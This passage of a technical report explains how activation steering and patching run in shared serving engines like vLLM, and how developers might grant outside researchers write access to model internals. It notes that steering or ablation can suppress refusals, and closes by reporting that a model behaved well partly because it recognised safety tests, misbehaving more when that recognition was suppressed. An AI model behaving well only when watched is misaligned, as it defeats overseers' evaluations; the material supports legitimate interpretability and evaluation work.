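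An edit can leak into other requests through the shared cache. Suppose a user edits position 20 of a 40-token prompt, and the engine caches tokens in blocks of 16. The first block is unaffected, but the second contains the edited position, and the engine stores it under its ordinary cache key. Another request that begins with the same 32 tokens then receives the edited keys and values, even if its sender didn't ask for an edit. The contamination can last a long time. According to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), popular blocks stay cached indefinitely because the engine evicts those that have gone unused the longest.

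The server skips an edit at position 20 if an ordinary request with the same prompt ran first, because the engine loads the stored blocks instead of running that position through the model. The hook then has nothing to change. In *Inside the Trap* (2026), a repeated 1,024-token request reused 1,023 tokens on SGLang and 1,008 on vLLM, which stores only full blocks of 16 tokens. A hook would have run on only the last token in SGLang and the last 16 in vLLM.

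Patching sweeps are especially vulnerable to prefix caching because they send the same prompt hundreds of times. If the unpatched run comes first, later patches to the cached tokens have no effect, and the researcher may conclude that none of those sites matter. If a patched run comes first, its edit can carry over into all the other runs. Reading activations at the cached tokens also fails, because the engine doesn't recompute them. A 15-token prompt would avoid these problems on vLLM, but only because vLLM caches full blocks and the prompt is too short to fill one.

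Generated text has the same problem, because vLLM also stores blocks that fill up during decoding, so the next turn of a conversation can reuse the cache from steered replies. But *Inside the Trap* notes that vLLM and SGLang protect a conversation's cache only while one of its requests is running. If the server evicts the blocks between turns, it recomputes the earlier replies as part of the new prompt, and a vector meant only for generated tokens no longer applies to them. The same experiment could then give different results depending on how busy the server is.

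The simplest remedy is to turn prefix caching off. According to the forum thread *Kv cache when disable Prefix Caching*, requests on vLLM then share no cache. The engine must process every prompt in full, which is fine for short prompts but takes a lot of compute for long documents.

The other remedy is to separate the keys. vLLM accepts a `cache_salt` with each request. This text becomes part of the first block's key and therefore affects the keys of all later blocks, so only requests with the same salt can share blocks. The salt is meant to stop users from learning about each other's prompts through response times, but it can also separate requests with different edits. Some hosted services also offer it, as Weights & Biases' *Prefix caching* describes.

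A server could generate the salt from a full description of the edit: the layers, the values, the operation and the positions. Two requests with the same edit could then share a cache safely, because the stored blocks contain its effects. The positions must be numbers, since "last prompt token" refers to a different token if a later request continues the same text. For resample ablation, the salt must change with every draw.

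The salt also unnecessarily prevents sharing of blocks before the edit. A more precise scheme would change the cache keys only from the edited block onward. vLLM already has a precedent in Activated LoRA, a type of adapter that takes effect partway through the text. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes how the base model and the adapter share all the blocks before that point.

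Cache steering also requires the server to copy a physical block before editing it, because several running requests can use the same block and a direct write would affect all of those requests.

Users should also be able to check that the separation worked, and the interface can help by reporting how many cached tokens each request reused. *Inside the Trap* emptied the cache before each run, then sent a request that had previously reused over 1,000 tokens and confirmed that it now reused none.

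Not every tool supports separate keys. OrigaMI, an extension of vLLM by Blum and colleagues, lets users choose different interventions for different requests, but not when those requests share a prefix cache. Blum and colleagues list this as a limitation.

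## Running writes inside a shared serving engine

The hooks shown so far are written for a model with one user. A serving engine such as vLLM runs many users' requests together and rearranges the forward pass to do this quickly. A hook that works on a private copy of the model may fail with an error, do nothing or change another user's output. Shared prefix caches are one cause, as the last section explained. The others are how the engine batches requests, launches the computation and divides the model among graphics cards (GPUs).

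### Several users in one array

On a private model, the array that a hook receives has separate axes for the prompt and the position. In a serving engine, these two become one. Blum and colleagues describe how the engine picks a new batch for every forward pass, mixes prompts in prefill with answers in decoding, and flattens them into an array with one row per token. Suppose users A and C are each generating a token while user B's prompt is in prefill:

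| Row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A | B | B | B | B | C |
| Token | newest | The | Colosseum | is | in | newest |

On a private model, `output[:, 1] = 0` zeroes the activation at "Colosseum". In the flat array, the second axis indexes the coordinates, so the same line zeroes one coordinate of all six tokens, including those of A and C, without raising an error.

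The plugin *vLLM-lens* avoids this by reading two lists that vLLM keeps for each pass. One gives the row where each request starts, which here is 0, 1 and 5, with 6 marking the end. The other says which request is which. In simplified form, the hook does this:

```python
for i, request in enumerate(req_ids):
    start, end = query_start_loc[i], query_start_loc[i + 1]
    if request in vectors:
        output[start:end] += vectors[request]
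```

If steering applies only to B, the hook changes rows 1 to 4. In the next pass, B has a single row and other requests may have joined or finished, so the hook looks up the boundaries on every pass. To edit only "Colosseum", the hook has to add the token's index in the prompt (1, counting from zero) to B's starting row, which gives row 2. If earlier passes have already processed part of B's prompt, the hook also has to subtract the number of tokens they processed.

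The user sends the edit with the request, as a vector with a list of layers, a strength, an option to match norms and, if needed, a list of positions. Two users can therefore steer the model in opposite directions in the same batch while a third uses the unedited model.

### Operations recorded in advance

A GPU runs a forward pass as a long series of small programs called kernels, which the CPU normally launches one at a time. During decoding, many kernels finish so quickly that launching them can take longer than running them. Engines avoid this delay with CUDA graphs. According to *Breaking the Ice* (2026), vLLM runs a dummy forward pass when it starts, records the GPU operations, and replays the recording for real requests. vLLM needs a separate recording for each batch size, so engines make recordings for a fixed set of sizes and pad smaller batches to fit.

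A PyTorch hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, and replaying the recorded graph runs no Python. A hook attached after the recording therefore never runs. If the user attaches it earlier, it runs only during the recording, and the graph keeps whatever GPU operations the hook launched. The dummy tokens used in the recording determine which branch of an `if` statement the hook takes, and every later request replays that branch. The token counter from the last section would stop counting as soon as the recording ended.

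The easy solution is to run the engine in eager mode, without CUDA graphs, so that hooks run as usual. This is slow because the CPU has to launch each kernel individually.

To keep the graph, the write must consist of the same GPU operations in every pass. For steering, the engine can record this operation for every row r:

h[r] + m[r] · v

The server stores the vector v and the switches m[r] at fixed addresses in GPU memory. Between passes, it changes the values there, and the recorded operation uses the new values. To steer only B in the example, the server sets m to (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0).

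*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, November 2026), a report on IBM's open-source plugin, describes steering that is built into the CUDA graph by default. The operator lists the method, strength, layers and vector in a configuration file, and each request can override them. The plugin also accepts ordinary PyTorch hooks, but they run only in eager mode. Ko and colleagues say the built-in operations slow decoding only slightly, but give no figure.

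OrigaMI, a vLLM extension, can build many interventions into one graph. A compiler inserts their kernels at the chosen layers before vLLM records the graph. A shared bitmask has one bit for each pair of request and intervention. Before each pass, the server fills in the bits for the current batch, and each kernel reads its own bits to determine which rows to change.

Conditional writes also stay on the GPU. For Conditional Refusal, the kernel that runs the test stores a yes or no for each token, which kernels at later layers read before adding the vector. The recorded operations run either way, and the test result changes only their effect on the activations.

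An operator can also switch off an intervention for everyone. OrigaMI does this by disabling its kernels in the recorded graph, which takes microseconds. In Blum and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B, restarting vLLM to record a new graph ended all requests in progress and took 28 seconds. Recording took about 70% of that time. The recording time seems to depend heavily on the setup, since *Breaking the Ice* reports only 1.8 seconds for 60 batch sizes on a model of similar size.

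EasySteer, the steering framework by Xu and colleagues, can run in three ways, according to Blum and colleagues:

- Simple steering with one vector can run inside the CUDA graph, at about the same speed as OrigaMI.
- More complex steering splits the graph into segments and runs Python code between them. This lowered throughput by up to 39%.
- The general version runs in eager mode. On four published methods, it lowered throughput by 56% to 82%, compared with at most 6% for OrigaMI.

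The fast mode does not support conditional steering or changes to router scores. Adding a condition to a working steering vector may therefore make the server much slower, even though checking the condition takes very little computation.

### Values that the GPU never stores

Engines also save time by fusing several steps into one kernel. The intermediate values then stay in the GPU's small on-chip memory and disappear when the kernel finishes. Attention scores are the main example. FlashAttention, the usual attention kernel in vLLM, works through the earlier tokens in blocks and immediately multiplies each block's partial scores into the output. It never stores the full table of scores, so a hook cannot read or change them. *nnterp* (2025), a library that gives models standard site names, lists this incompatibility as a limitation.

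OrigaMI can still read the largest scores with a modified kernel, FlashInspect. Suppose three earlier tokens have unnormalised weights of 2, 6 and 12, and the user wants every score above 0.2. The kernel divides each weight by the total so far:

| After token | Total so far | Score of the new token | Kept for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 3 | 20 | 0.6 | Yes |

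At the end, the kernel divides by the full total of 20 and gets 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so it drops the first token. A score can only fall as the total grows, so the kernel never discards a token it should keep. Because the scores sum to one, at most five can exceed 0.2, which limits the memory needed. On prompts of 16,000 tokens, FlashInspect lowered throughput by 5.2%, while computing the scores a second time lowered it by 19.9%.

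This helps only with reading. By the time the kernel has computed the final scores, it has already used them. An engine that writes to them would need a kernel that applies the edit before the multiplication, or a slower attention implementation that stores the whole table. Writing to an attention head's output is easier because that value reaches memory, and OrigaMI offers it as a site.

### A residual stream in two pieces

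*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steers reasoning models towards shorter answers by adding a vector at paragraph breaks. vLLM keeps the residual stream h as two separate tensors, the hidden state x and the residual r, where h = x + r. Vitenko's hook has to edit the sum, because a hook that changes only x can go wrong without any warning.

Suppose x = (1, 3) and r = (5, 2), so that h = (6, 5). Let u = (1, 0) be a direction to remove:

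| Operation | Intended result | Result if the hook edits only x |
|---|---|---|
| Add (2, 0) | (8, 5) | (8, 5) |
| Replace with (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (5, 2) |
| Remove the component along u | (0, 5) | (5, 5) |

Adding a fixed steering vector works either way, so testing the interface with one wouldn't reveal the mistake. Patching, ablation and clamping all need the sum, as does any steering whose strength depends on the size of the stream, such as Vitenko's. Here the length of h is 7.8, but the length of x alone is 3.2.

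A replacement also has to allow for rounding. Writing the new value to x and setting r to zero avoids the error that can occur if the hook leaves r alone and writes the new value minus r to x. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, that subtraction turns a new value of 1.5 into 2 if r is 256, because the format can't store −254.5 and rounds it to −254.

### A model on several GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU, so vLLM splits them across several. Tensor parallelism divides each layer among the GPUs in one machine, and pipeline parallelism gives each machine a group of consecutive layers.

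Under tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of a block's output. The GPUs then add up their parts, and each keeps a copy of the resulting residual stream. A user can read the stream from any GPU but must write to every copy. If only one of four GPUs added a steering vector v, the next layer would combine results computed from different inputs. *vLLM-lens* therefore steers on every GPU but reads from only one. The timing of the write also matters, because if each of the four GPUs adds v before they add up their parts, the stream receives 4v.

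Heads and neurons need the opposite treatment, because each exists on only one GPU. If four GPUs share 32 heads equally, head 20 is the fourth head on the third GPU. A hook that used index 20 on that GPU would fail, and one that edited the fourth head on every GPU would change heads 4, 12, 20 and 28.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that NDIF, the shared research service, sends the whole intervention graph to every GPU, although each GPU holds only a slice of the model's parameters. Under pipeline parallelism, the layers that an intervention reads and writes may also be on different machines. A test at layer 12 can then control a write at layer 50 only if the engine passes the test's result along with the activations.

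### Speed tests of writing

Published speed tests differ in what they compare, so their results don't belong in a single ranking.

| Test | Setup | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues | Patching one batch of 32 sentences in Llama-3.1-8B, without a serving engine | 0.33 to 0.35 seconds in all four libraries |
| Blum and colleagues | Steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B on two GPUs, with 250 requests sent at once | Time per token up by 154% (NNsight), 443% (TransformerLens) and 1.2% (OrigaMI) |
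| Xu and colleagues | Steering all 28 layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one GPU, in batches | Throughput down by 12.3% for answers of up to 128 tokens and 6.5% for up to 2,048 |

The first two results are compatible. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NNsight with TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit, all of which run their hooks in ordinary PyTorch. The edit takes almost no time, so the libraries were about equally fast, except on GPT-2 XL, where TransformerLens took 0.21 seconds and the others took 0.07. Blum and colleagues compared such libraries with vLLM, and the difference in speed comes mostly from losing vLLM's optimisations.

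Across steering and probing, NNsight and TransformerLens had even worse results for total throughput, processing 85% to 99.8% fewer tokens per second than plain vLLM. A 154% increase in time per token would by itself lower throughput by only 61%, so the libraries probably also handled fewer requests at once. Blum and colleagues ran TransformerLens only once and don't say which version of NNsight they used. The exact figures may not apply to current versions, but the gap is too large for these limitations to change the general conclusion.

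OrigaMI lowered throughput by only 1.84% on average across nine methods and up to four models, and by 9.7% with six methods active at once. Some methods made one of the models slightly faster, which the researchers traced to how the data lined up in memory, so differences of about a percentage point mean little.

Unlike the other operations, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) added substantial overhead. Running them on five layers raised the time per token by 13.5% to 42.8%, depending on the model. In a test on Llama-3.1-70B, five SAEs took up 11.5 gigabytes on each GPU, leaving less room for the key-value cache. The server handled about 35 requests at once with them and about 50 after OrigaMI switched them off and freed their memory. Blum and colleagues only read SAE features, but clamping a feature also needs the encoder and would probably use much of the same memory.

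Xu and colleagues used vectors of zeros so that steering couldn't change the length of the answers. In batches of short answers, steering one layer reduced throughput by 10.3%, and steering all 28 reduced it by 12.3%, so most of the loss doesn't come from the additions themselves. When the engine handled one request at a time, steering all layers reduced throughput by 21% for short answers and 16% for long ones.

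These losses are small compared with the 56% to 82% that Blum and colleagues measured for EasySteer's eager mode, but different baselines may explain much of the gap. Without steering, Xu and colleagues' engine generated 68 tokens per second for a single request. Their GPU can read the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model roughly 200 times per second, so a rate of 68 suggests that the baseline wasn't using CUDA graphs either. If so, their figures include the slowdown from steering itself but not from giving up CUDA graphs.

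### Speed tests of reading

The largest speedups reported for vLLM-lens come from a test of reading activations. Its developers generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on one GPU and saved the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-lens was 8.1 times as fast as PyTorch hooks on Hugging Face's library, 10.6 times as fast as version 0.6.3 of nnsight running on vLLM, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without reading activations. The developers ran the test on the cluster where they had optimised the plugin, which may have favoured it.

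In a later, provisional test, the developers of vLLM-lens found a development version of NNsight as fast as their own tool on one GPU, though it took 1.9 times as long on four. The earlier tenfold difference in speed is therefore no longer a good reason to avoid NNsight. Version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, supports vLLM and limits the user's code for each prompt to that prompt's rows.

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) presents DMI-Lib, which copies activations out of the GPU while the model continues running, and reports a slowdown of under 7%. This way of reading activations doesn't transfer easily to writes, because the model can't run layer 11 until a write at layer 10 is finished.

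### Who needs speed and who needs flexibility

The fast systems are fast because their operations are set in advance. OrigaMI offers 15 ready-made kernels, and users who need another must write one that runs entirely on the GPU. According to its documentation, vLLM-lens gives up flexibility for speed. It works on the residual stream, and users have to edit its source code to add other hooks. NNsight, by contrast, accepts almost any Python code at almost any site.

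For a company that steers or monitors every answer it serves, building a fixed set of interventions into the CUDA graph is the obvious choice. The company needs only a few interventions and rarely changes them, and even a 10% slowdown is expensive at that scale.

Researchers who patch activations, by contrast, often need access to individual heads, frozen values or calculations that nobody has programmed before, but they may generate only one token per run. CUDA graphs would save little time on a sweep of 1,200 short prompts with such short outputs, so eager mode on a research server is probably good enough.

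Researchers who steer a large model as it generates thousands of long answers need the speed of a serving engine but usually only a few kinds of write, so vLLM-lens, vLLM Hook or EasySteer would suit most of them. It makes sense to develop a method with NNsight on a small sample and move to a faster system once the write no longer needs to change.

This trade-off may become less severe. In *Introducing*, Lin (2026) presents interp-engine, which is built on vLLM and allows reads and writes at 34 standard sites at what he calls near-production speeds. He reports over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library on one large model, but that library is a slow baseline, and the comparison doesn't measure how much the writes reduce speed relative to plain vLLM.

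### Four tests of a write interface

Several of the mistakes above raise no error, so an interface needs tests with known answers. All four of these can use short prompts:

| Test | Correct result | Mistakes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a run with its own activations | Nothing changes | Mismatched positions, lost precision, only part of the stream replaced |
| Add a vector of zeros | Nothing changes | Side effects of switching the write on |
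| Replace the whole final-layer state at the last prompt token with the source run's | The source run's prediction | A write that never runs, or that reaches the wrong row or half of the stream |
| Steer one request strongly | Other requests stay the same | Writes that leak between users |

A hook that never runs passes the first two tests, and so does a patch that reads and writes consistently at the wrong token. The third test catches both mistakes because passing it requires a particular change. As in the patching sweep, overwriting the last vector before the logits must switch the answer, and all the logits for the next token should match those of the source run. Later tokens may differ because they still attend to the destination prompt.

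If the interface rescales vectors to match the size of the activations, the zero-vector test makes it divide by zero, because rescaling divides by the vector's length. The interface should treat a zero vector separately or reject the request.

For the fourth test, the operator should run the same batch twice, steering one request only in the second run, and compare the other requests' logits between runs. Prefix caching should be off or use separate keys, because a leak through the cache could otherwise look like a batching fault.

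Developers already run some correctness checks. Blum and colleagues found that OrigaMI without steering produced exactly the same tokens as plain vLLM, and they also checked batches whose requests used different interventions. Vitenko checked whether edits were applied to the intended tokens. Lin compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found errors in some of the other tools. *nnterp* also runs validation tests, but warns that these sanity checks may miss subtle bugs.

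### How close is close enough

Even when "nothing changes", some digits can differ, because computers round after each calculation and the order of additions affects the result. For example, bfloat16 can store only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 rounds back to 256, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Kernels usually add in a more precise format, which makes such differences much smaller but doesn't remove them.

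A forward pass contains many long sums, and the GPU may divide them up differently for different batch sizes. As a result, the same prompt can get slightly different logits on a busy server than on a quiet one. Moving from a CUDA graph to eager mode, or from two GPUs to four, can have the same effect.

The tolerance should therefore come from measurement. The operator can run one unedited prompt many times under different loads and record the largest difference in any logit. If that difference is 0.03, a self-patch that shifts the logits by 0.02 passes and one that shifts them by 0.5 fails. If the operator keeps the batch, software and hardware identical, the differences should be zero or close to it, so the tolerance can be much tighter.

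Comparing logits is safer than comparing text. If the two leading tokens have logits of 14.00 and 13.98, a harmless difference of 0.03 can swap them, and the rest of the answer may then differ. A real error can leave a short answer unchanged if the leading token is far ahead.

Mixture-of-experts models need extra care in the fourth test because steering one request can send its tokens to different experts. This changes how many tokens each expert processes in that pass, which can slightly change the rounding for a neighbouring request even though no edit has touched its rows. A small difference is acceptable, but it shouldn't grow steadily with the strength of the steering vector.

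## How much write access outside researchers can be given

Anyone with enough hardware can make these edits on an open model, and NDIF runs them for researchers who don't have the hardware. The developer of a closed model decides what outsiders may change, and could offer several kinds of interface between a chat window and full control.

### Six interfaces

The table orders them by how much freedom they give the user.

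| Interface | Steering | Ablation | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of features to turn up or down | Listed features only | Listed features only, set to zero | No |
| Uploaded vectors, which the server adds | Fixed vectors | Gaussian noise; other types only if the user can read activations | Only if the user can read activations |
| Stored activations, named by handle | Vectors made from stored runs | Zero, mean and resample | Yes |
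| Restricted language of operations | Also clamping, directional ablation and conditions | All, but finding the optimal constant needs gradients | Yes, including path patching |
| Intervention graph | Also the user's own formulas | Same as above | Yes, including path patching |
| Arbitrary code | All | All | All |

Anthropic tried the narrowest kind of write access in 2024. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future*, testers got sample code and a subset of Claude's internal features, and could strengthen individual concepts to change the model's output. Anthropic said the interface was not meant for production use and might be changed or discontinued at any time. It doesn't seem to have publicly announced a general release or a shutdown. Claude's ordinary interface still gives much less access. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues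 (2026) had to leave Claude out of a comparison of models in *Surrogate Fidelity* because it doesn't give users log-probabilities.

Researchers who can only adjust features on a provider's list can't ablate an attention head, because heads aren't on the list. They can't patch activations either, unless the provider also lets them copy a feature's value from one prompt to another. That would patch the activation along a single direction, chosen by the provider.

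If users can upload vectors for the server to add to activations, they can steer in any direction. Patching also requires read access. Suppose the activation is (1, 2) at "Colosseum" and (4, 0) at "Louvre". A user who can read both activations can upload the difference, (3, −2), which the server adds to the first to get the second. Patching two layers this way takes an extra run, because the edit at layer 10 changes the activation at layer 12, and the user has to read the new value before calculating what to add there. Directional ablation is impractical while the model generates text, because the amount to subtract depends on each new token's activation.

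Handles avoid this problem for patching because the server replaces one activation with another, and the user doesn't need to see either one. If the server can also average and subtract stored activations, users can build difference-of-means vectors without seeing any values. But they can't use a vector they trained elsewhere, clamp a direction, or make a write depend on a test.

A restricted language lets researchers choose from a fixed menu of operations, such as replace, add, project out and compare with a threshold. OrigaMI's ready-made kernels are close to this, as are pyvene configurations that use only built-in types. A restricted language can't run a method like FLAS, which needs the server to apply the user's own neural network at every token. An intervention graph can, because users can combine operations freely, provided the server accepts the ones the method needs. NDIF was built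 around such graphs, but current versions of NNsight accept almost any Python code, so the distinction between a graph and arbitrary code is no longer clear.

Anthropic's internal tool Garçon, which the company described in 2021, let its researchers run arbitrary Python code inside a large model. This supports every method in the table, but several people couldn't safely share one running copy of the model, because one person's code could read or change another's work. Colleagues can accept this risk or each start their own copy. A service for outside researchers can't accept it, and separate copies are expensive because each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes of GPU memory at two bytes per parameter, before it processes any text.

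### What developers have to worry about

More freedom doesn't always mean more risk, because developers have three separate concerns and each arises at a different point in the table.

**Writes can weaken safeguards.** The argument has three premises: a write can suppress trained behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests; someone with write access would use it to get harmful help; and no other protection would stop them. The first premise is well supported, since steering and directional ablation both change how often models refuse. Uploaded vectors already carry this risk, so moving from them to a restricted language would allow many more experiments and probably add little danger of this kind.

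Whether the second premise holds depends on who has access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that some evaluators query "helpful-only" versions of a model, which don't refuse, and that a malicious evaluator could misuse these. Steering the ordinary model past its refusals would add little to the harm that someone with such a version could already cause. The third premise is false if separate filters check the model's output, because an activation write doesn't change the filters. But filters make mistakes, and evaluators often need them switched off.

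**Returned values can reveal how the model works.** The concern is that activations and probabilities carry information about the model's design, that a competitor could use this information, and that the developer can't take it back after release. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier research in which log-probabilities alone exposed details such as d, the size of a model's internal vectors. Some write interfaces reveal such details directly. Users must know d to upload a vector of the right length, and a list of sites from layer 1 to layer 80 shows how deep the model is. Handles don't require users to know d, and a provider could describe sites by relative depth, such as "a quarter of the way through".

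The second premise depends heavily on the quantity of data. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that training data can be extremely valuable but only in bulk, so developers should find it fairly easy to contain. The same may be true of activations. For a 15-token prompt in the earlier example of an 80-layer model, the residual stream contains about 9.8 million numbers, but a full patching sweep needs to return only 1,200 scores.

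**User code can endanger other users.** Code that runs inside the model's process can access whatever that process holds, including other people's prompts and the weights. Checking arbitrary code in advance is unreliable, so a developer who accepts such code has to isolate each user. A restricted language removes most of this risk because the server runs only operations that the developer wrote, but the developer's own code may still apply an edit to the wrong row of a batch or leave it in a shared cache.

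### Which safeguard answers which concern

| Safeguard | Weakened safeguards | Leaked details | Danger to other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting users | Mostly | Partly | Only deliberate harm |
| Limiting what the server returns | Only if it withholds text | Mostly | No |
| Computing scores on the server | Yes, if only scores leave it | Mostly | No |
| Restricting operations | No | Partly | Mostly |
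| Working on site | Mostly | Mostly | No |

Vetting is the most direct way to guard against misuse, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes or protect against someone who steals a researcher's login. Limits on output apply to everyone, but they do little against misuse as long as the user can read the model's answers.

Returning only scores from the server can address both misuse and leaks. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a vector makes a model help with dangerous requests. The server could generate answers, grade them with a classifier and return only the share in which the model complied, without releasing any harmful text. But the researcher couldn't read the answers to check the grading. A steered model may produce nonsense that the classifier counts as compliance, which would make a harmless vector look dangerous. As a compromise, the developer's staff could read a random sample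 of the answers and report how often the classifier was wrong.

Scores can still leak information if users can define them freely and request as many as they like, because each score reveals a little more. The server would need to offer a fixed set of scores, such as the logit difference between two tokens, and limit the number of requests. A limit of a few thousand would be enough for an ordinary sweep but not for testing every pair of sites.

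On-site work lets the developer control what leaves the building, so researchers can see more. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, argues that employee-like access can allow deeper and more flexible assessments under stronger security controls. But few people can work this way, and others can't easily repeat their experiments. On-site work suits an audit much better than ordinary research, in which many groups need to try many ideas.

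### What researchers and policy papers recommend

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. Their taxonomy has a category for modifying a model, which covers changing its parameters, activations and attention, and residual stream, and inserting the user's own functions. They list modifying activations in place as essential for at least some worthwhile interpretability projects that were practical at the time.

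Bucknall and Trager leave write access out of their core list of features for a research interface. The list contains more information about models, access to logits, a choice of sampling methods, stable model versions, fine-tuning, and access to families of related models. Many evaluations at the time needed only sampled text, and the interviewed researchers disagreed about how soon interpretability would produce reliable tests. Bucknall and Trager expected access to internals to become more important if interpretability produced such tests.

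Stable model versions matter at least as much for write access as for text access, because an unannounced update can invalidate stored vectors. If a replication then fails, the researcher can't tell whether the update caused the failure.

Charnock and colleagues, writing in January 2026, propose three levels of access for people who test models for dangerous capabilities:

- AL1: text in and text out, with minimal information about the model
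- AL2: limited access to internals, such as log-probabilities or some activations, with substantial information
- AL3: full access, including activations, gradients and fine-tuning, with comprehensive information

They suggest AL3 when a model has a large jump in capabilities, when the decision to release it depends on the results, or when privacy-preserving tools can support this level of access. They argue that developers can probably keep the security risks manageable by combining legal and physical safeguards with interfaces that let evaluators use some of these techniques without direct access to the weights. But their definition of AL3 doesn't say whether "access to activations" means reading them or also writing them, so a developer could meet it with an interface that supports probes but not patching.

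The most cautious assessment comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk, and concludes that write access to internals is the riskiest. The paper draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

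| Risk | Text queries | Reading internals | Writing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Reconstruction of how it was made | Low | Medium | – |
| Manipulation of the model | – | – | High |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use for real-world harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
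| Access that outlasts its approval | Medium | – | High |

These ratings are less relevant to patching and steering than they seem, because "writing internals" combines changes to activations with fine-tuning, other changes to weights and the removal of safety controls. The examples for the high ratings, such as poisoning and backdoors, are mostly lasting changes to the model. Hurel and colleagues define manipulation as a persistent change that affects all later users, and contrast it with a jailbreak, whose effect ends with the session. By that definition, an activation write on a server that keeps caches separate is closer to a jailbreak. For bypassing safeguards, text queries already have the same high rating as writes.

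Their table of controls also leaves out manipulation, the only one of the eight risks that they assign to writing but not to reading or querying. For the other seven, it lists measures including secure environments that don't allow exports, interfaces limited to a defined task, session logs and credentials that expire automatically. Rating temporary activation writes separately from changes to weights would let developers apply the strictest controls to lasting changes and allow temporary ones more widely.

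### What the autumn 2026 arrangements allow

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access like that of their own employees. Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce.

| Assessor | Published description of access |
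|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected released and unreleased models and training checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals on Goodfire's own platform |
| METR at OpenAI | Sampling from checkpoints of one large training run, plus its transcripts and monitoring records |
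| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning text, selected internal evaluations and past transcripts |

None of these descriptions mentions writing activations.

METR's access at Anthropic probably comes closest to giving outside researchers write access in practice. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. Сизов reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), that six METR researchers have employee-level access and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. If that access includes the internal tools Anthropic uses for steering, the METR researchers may be able to make their own changes to a model's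 forward pass.

The restrictions then apply mainly to publication. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, including information about model architecture. This could limit what interpretability researchers publish, because describing an activation write means naming the layer and the site. A researcher who found that an edit at one layer exposed deceptive behaviour might have to publish the finding without saying which layer.

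METR's first report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redaction can remove. It examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research and doesn't involve activations. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR was allowed to say so and to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers can at least judge how much they are taking on trust.

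OpenAI's programme, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. It provides a secure on-site environment and gives each assessor a separate task. The company says assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the evaluation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it doesn't meet the promise of employee-level access. Many safety researchers made the same complaint to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

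Goodfire is the assessor most likely to edit activations, because its task is to use interpretability to monitor and debug training. Analysing the model's internals could easily include patching or steering, though the published description doesn't say so. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so outsiders may learn only some of them.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them aligned or under control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this access as "scoped" and stresses the company's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI has promised the tools and compute for independent testing. That promise could cover experiments on activations, but the listed resources are mostly models, data and records.

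Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the limits most explicitly. Transluce's staff have access for six weeks from early December 2026, and Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can request more access during the pilot, and it will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. If it asked to steer a model or patch its activations, the public would learn whether OpenAI had agreed.

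### What insiders can test with a write

Developers already use activation writes in their own safety testing. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model indicated it suspected a test in about 13% of the conversations run by an automated tester. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in ordinary use.

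Anthropic's researchers looked for a model's internal representations related to being tested and used steering to suppress them during safety tests. In some tests, the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggests that its good behaviour without steering depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

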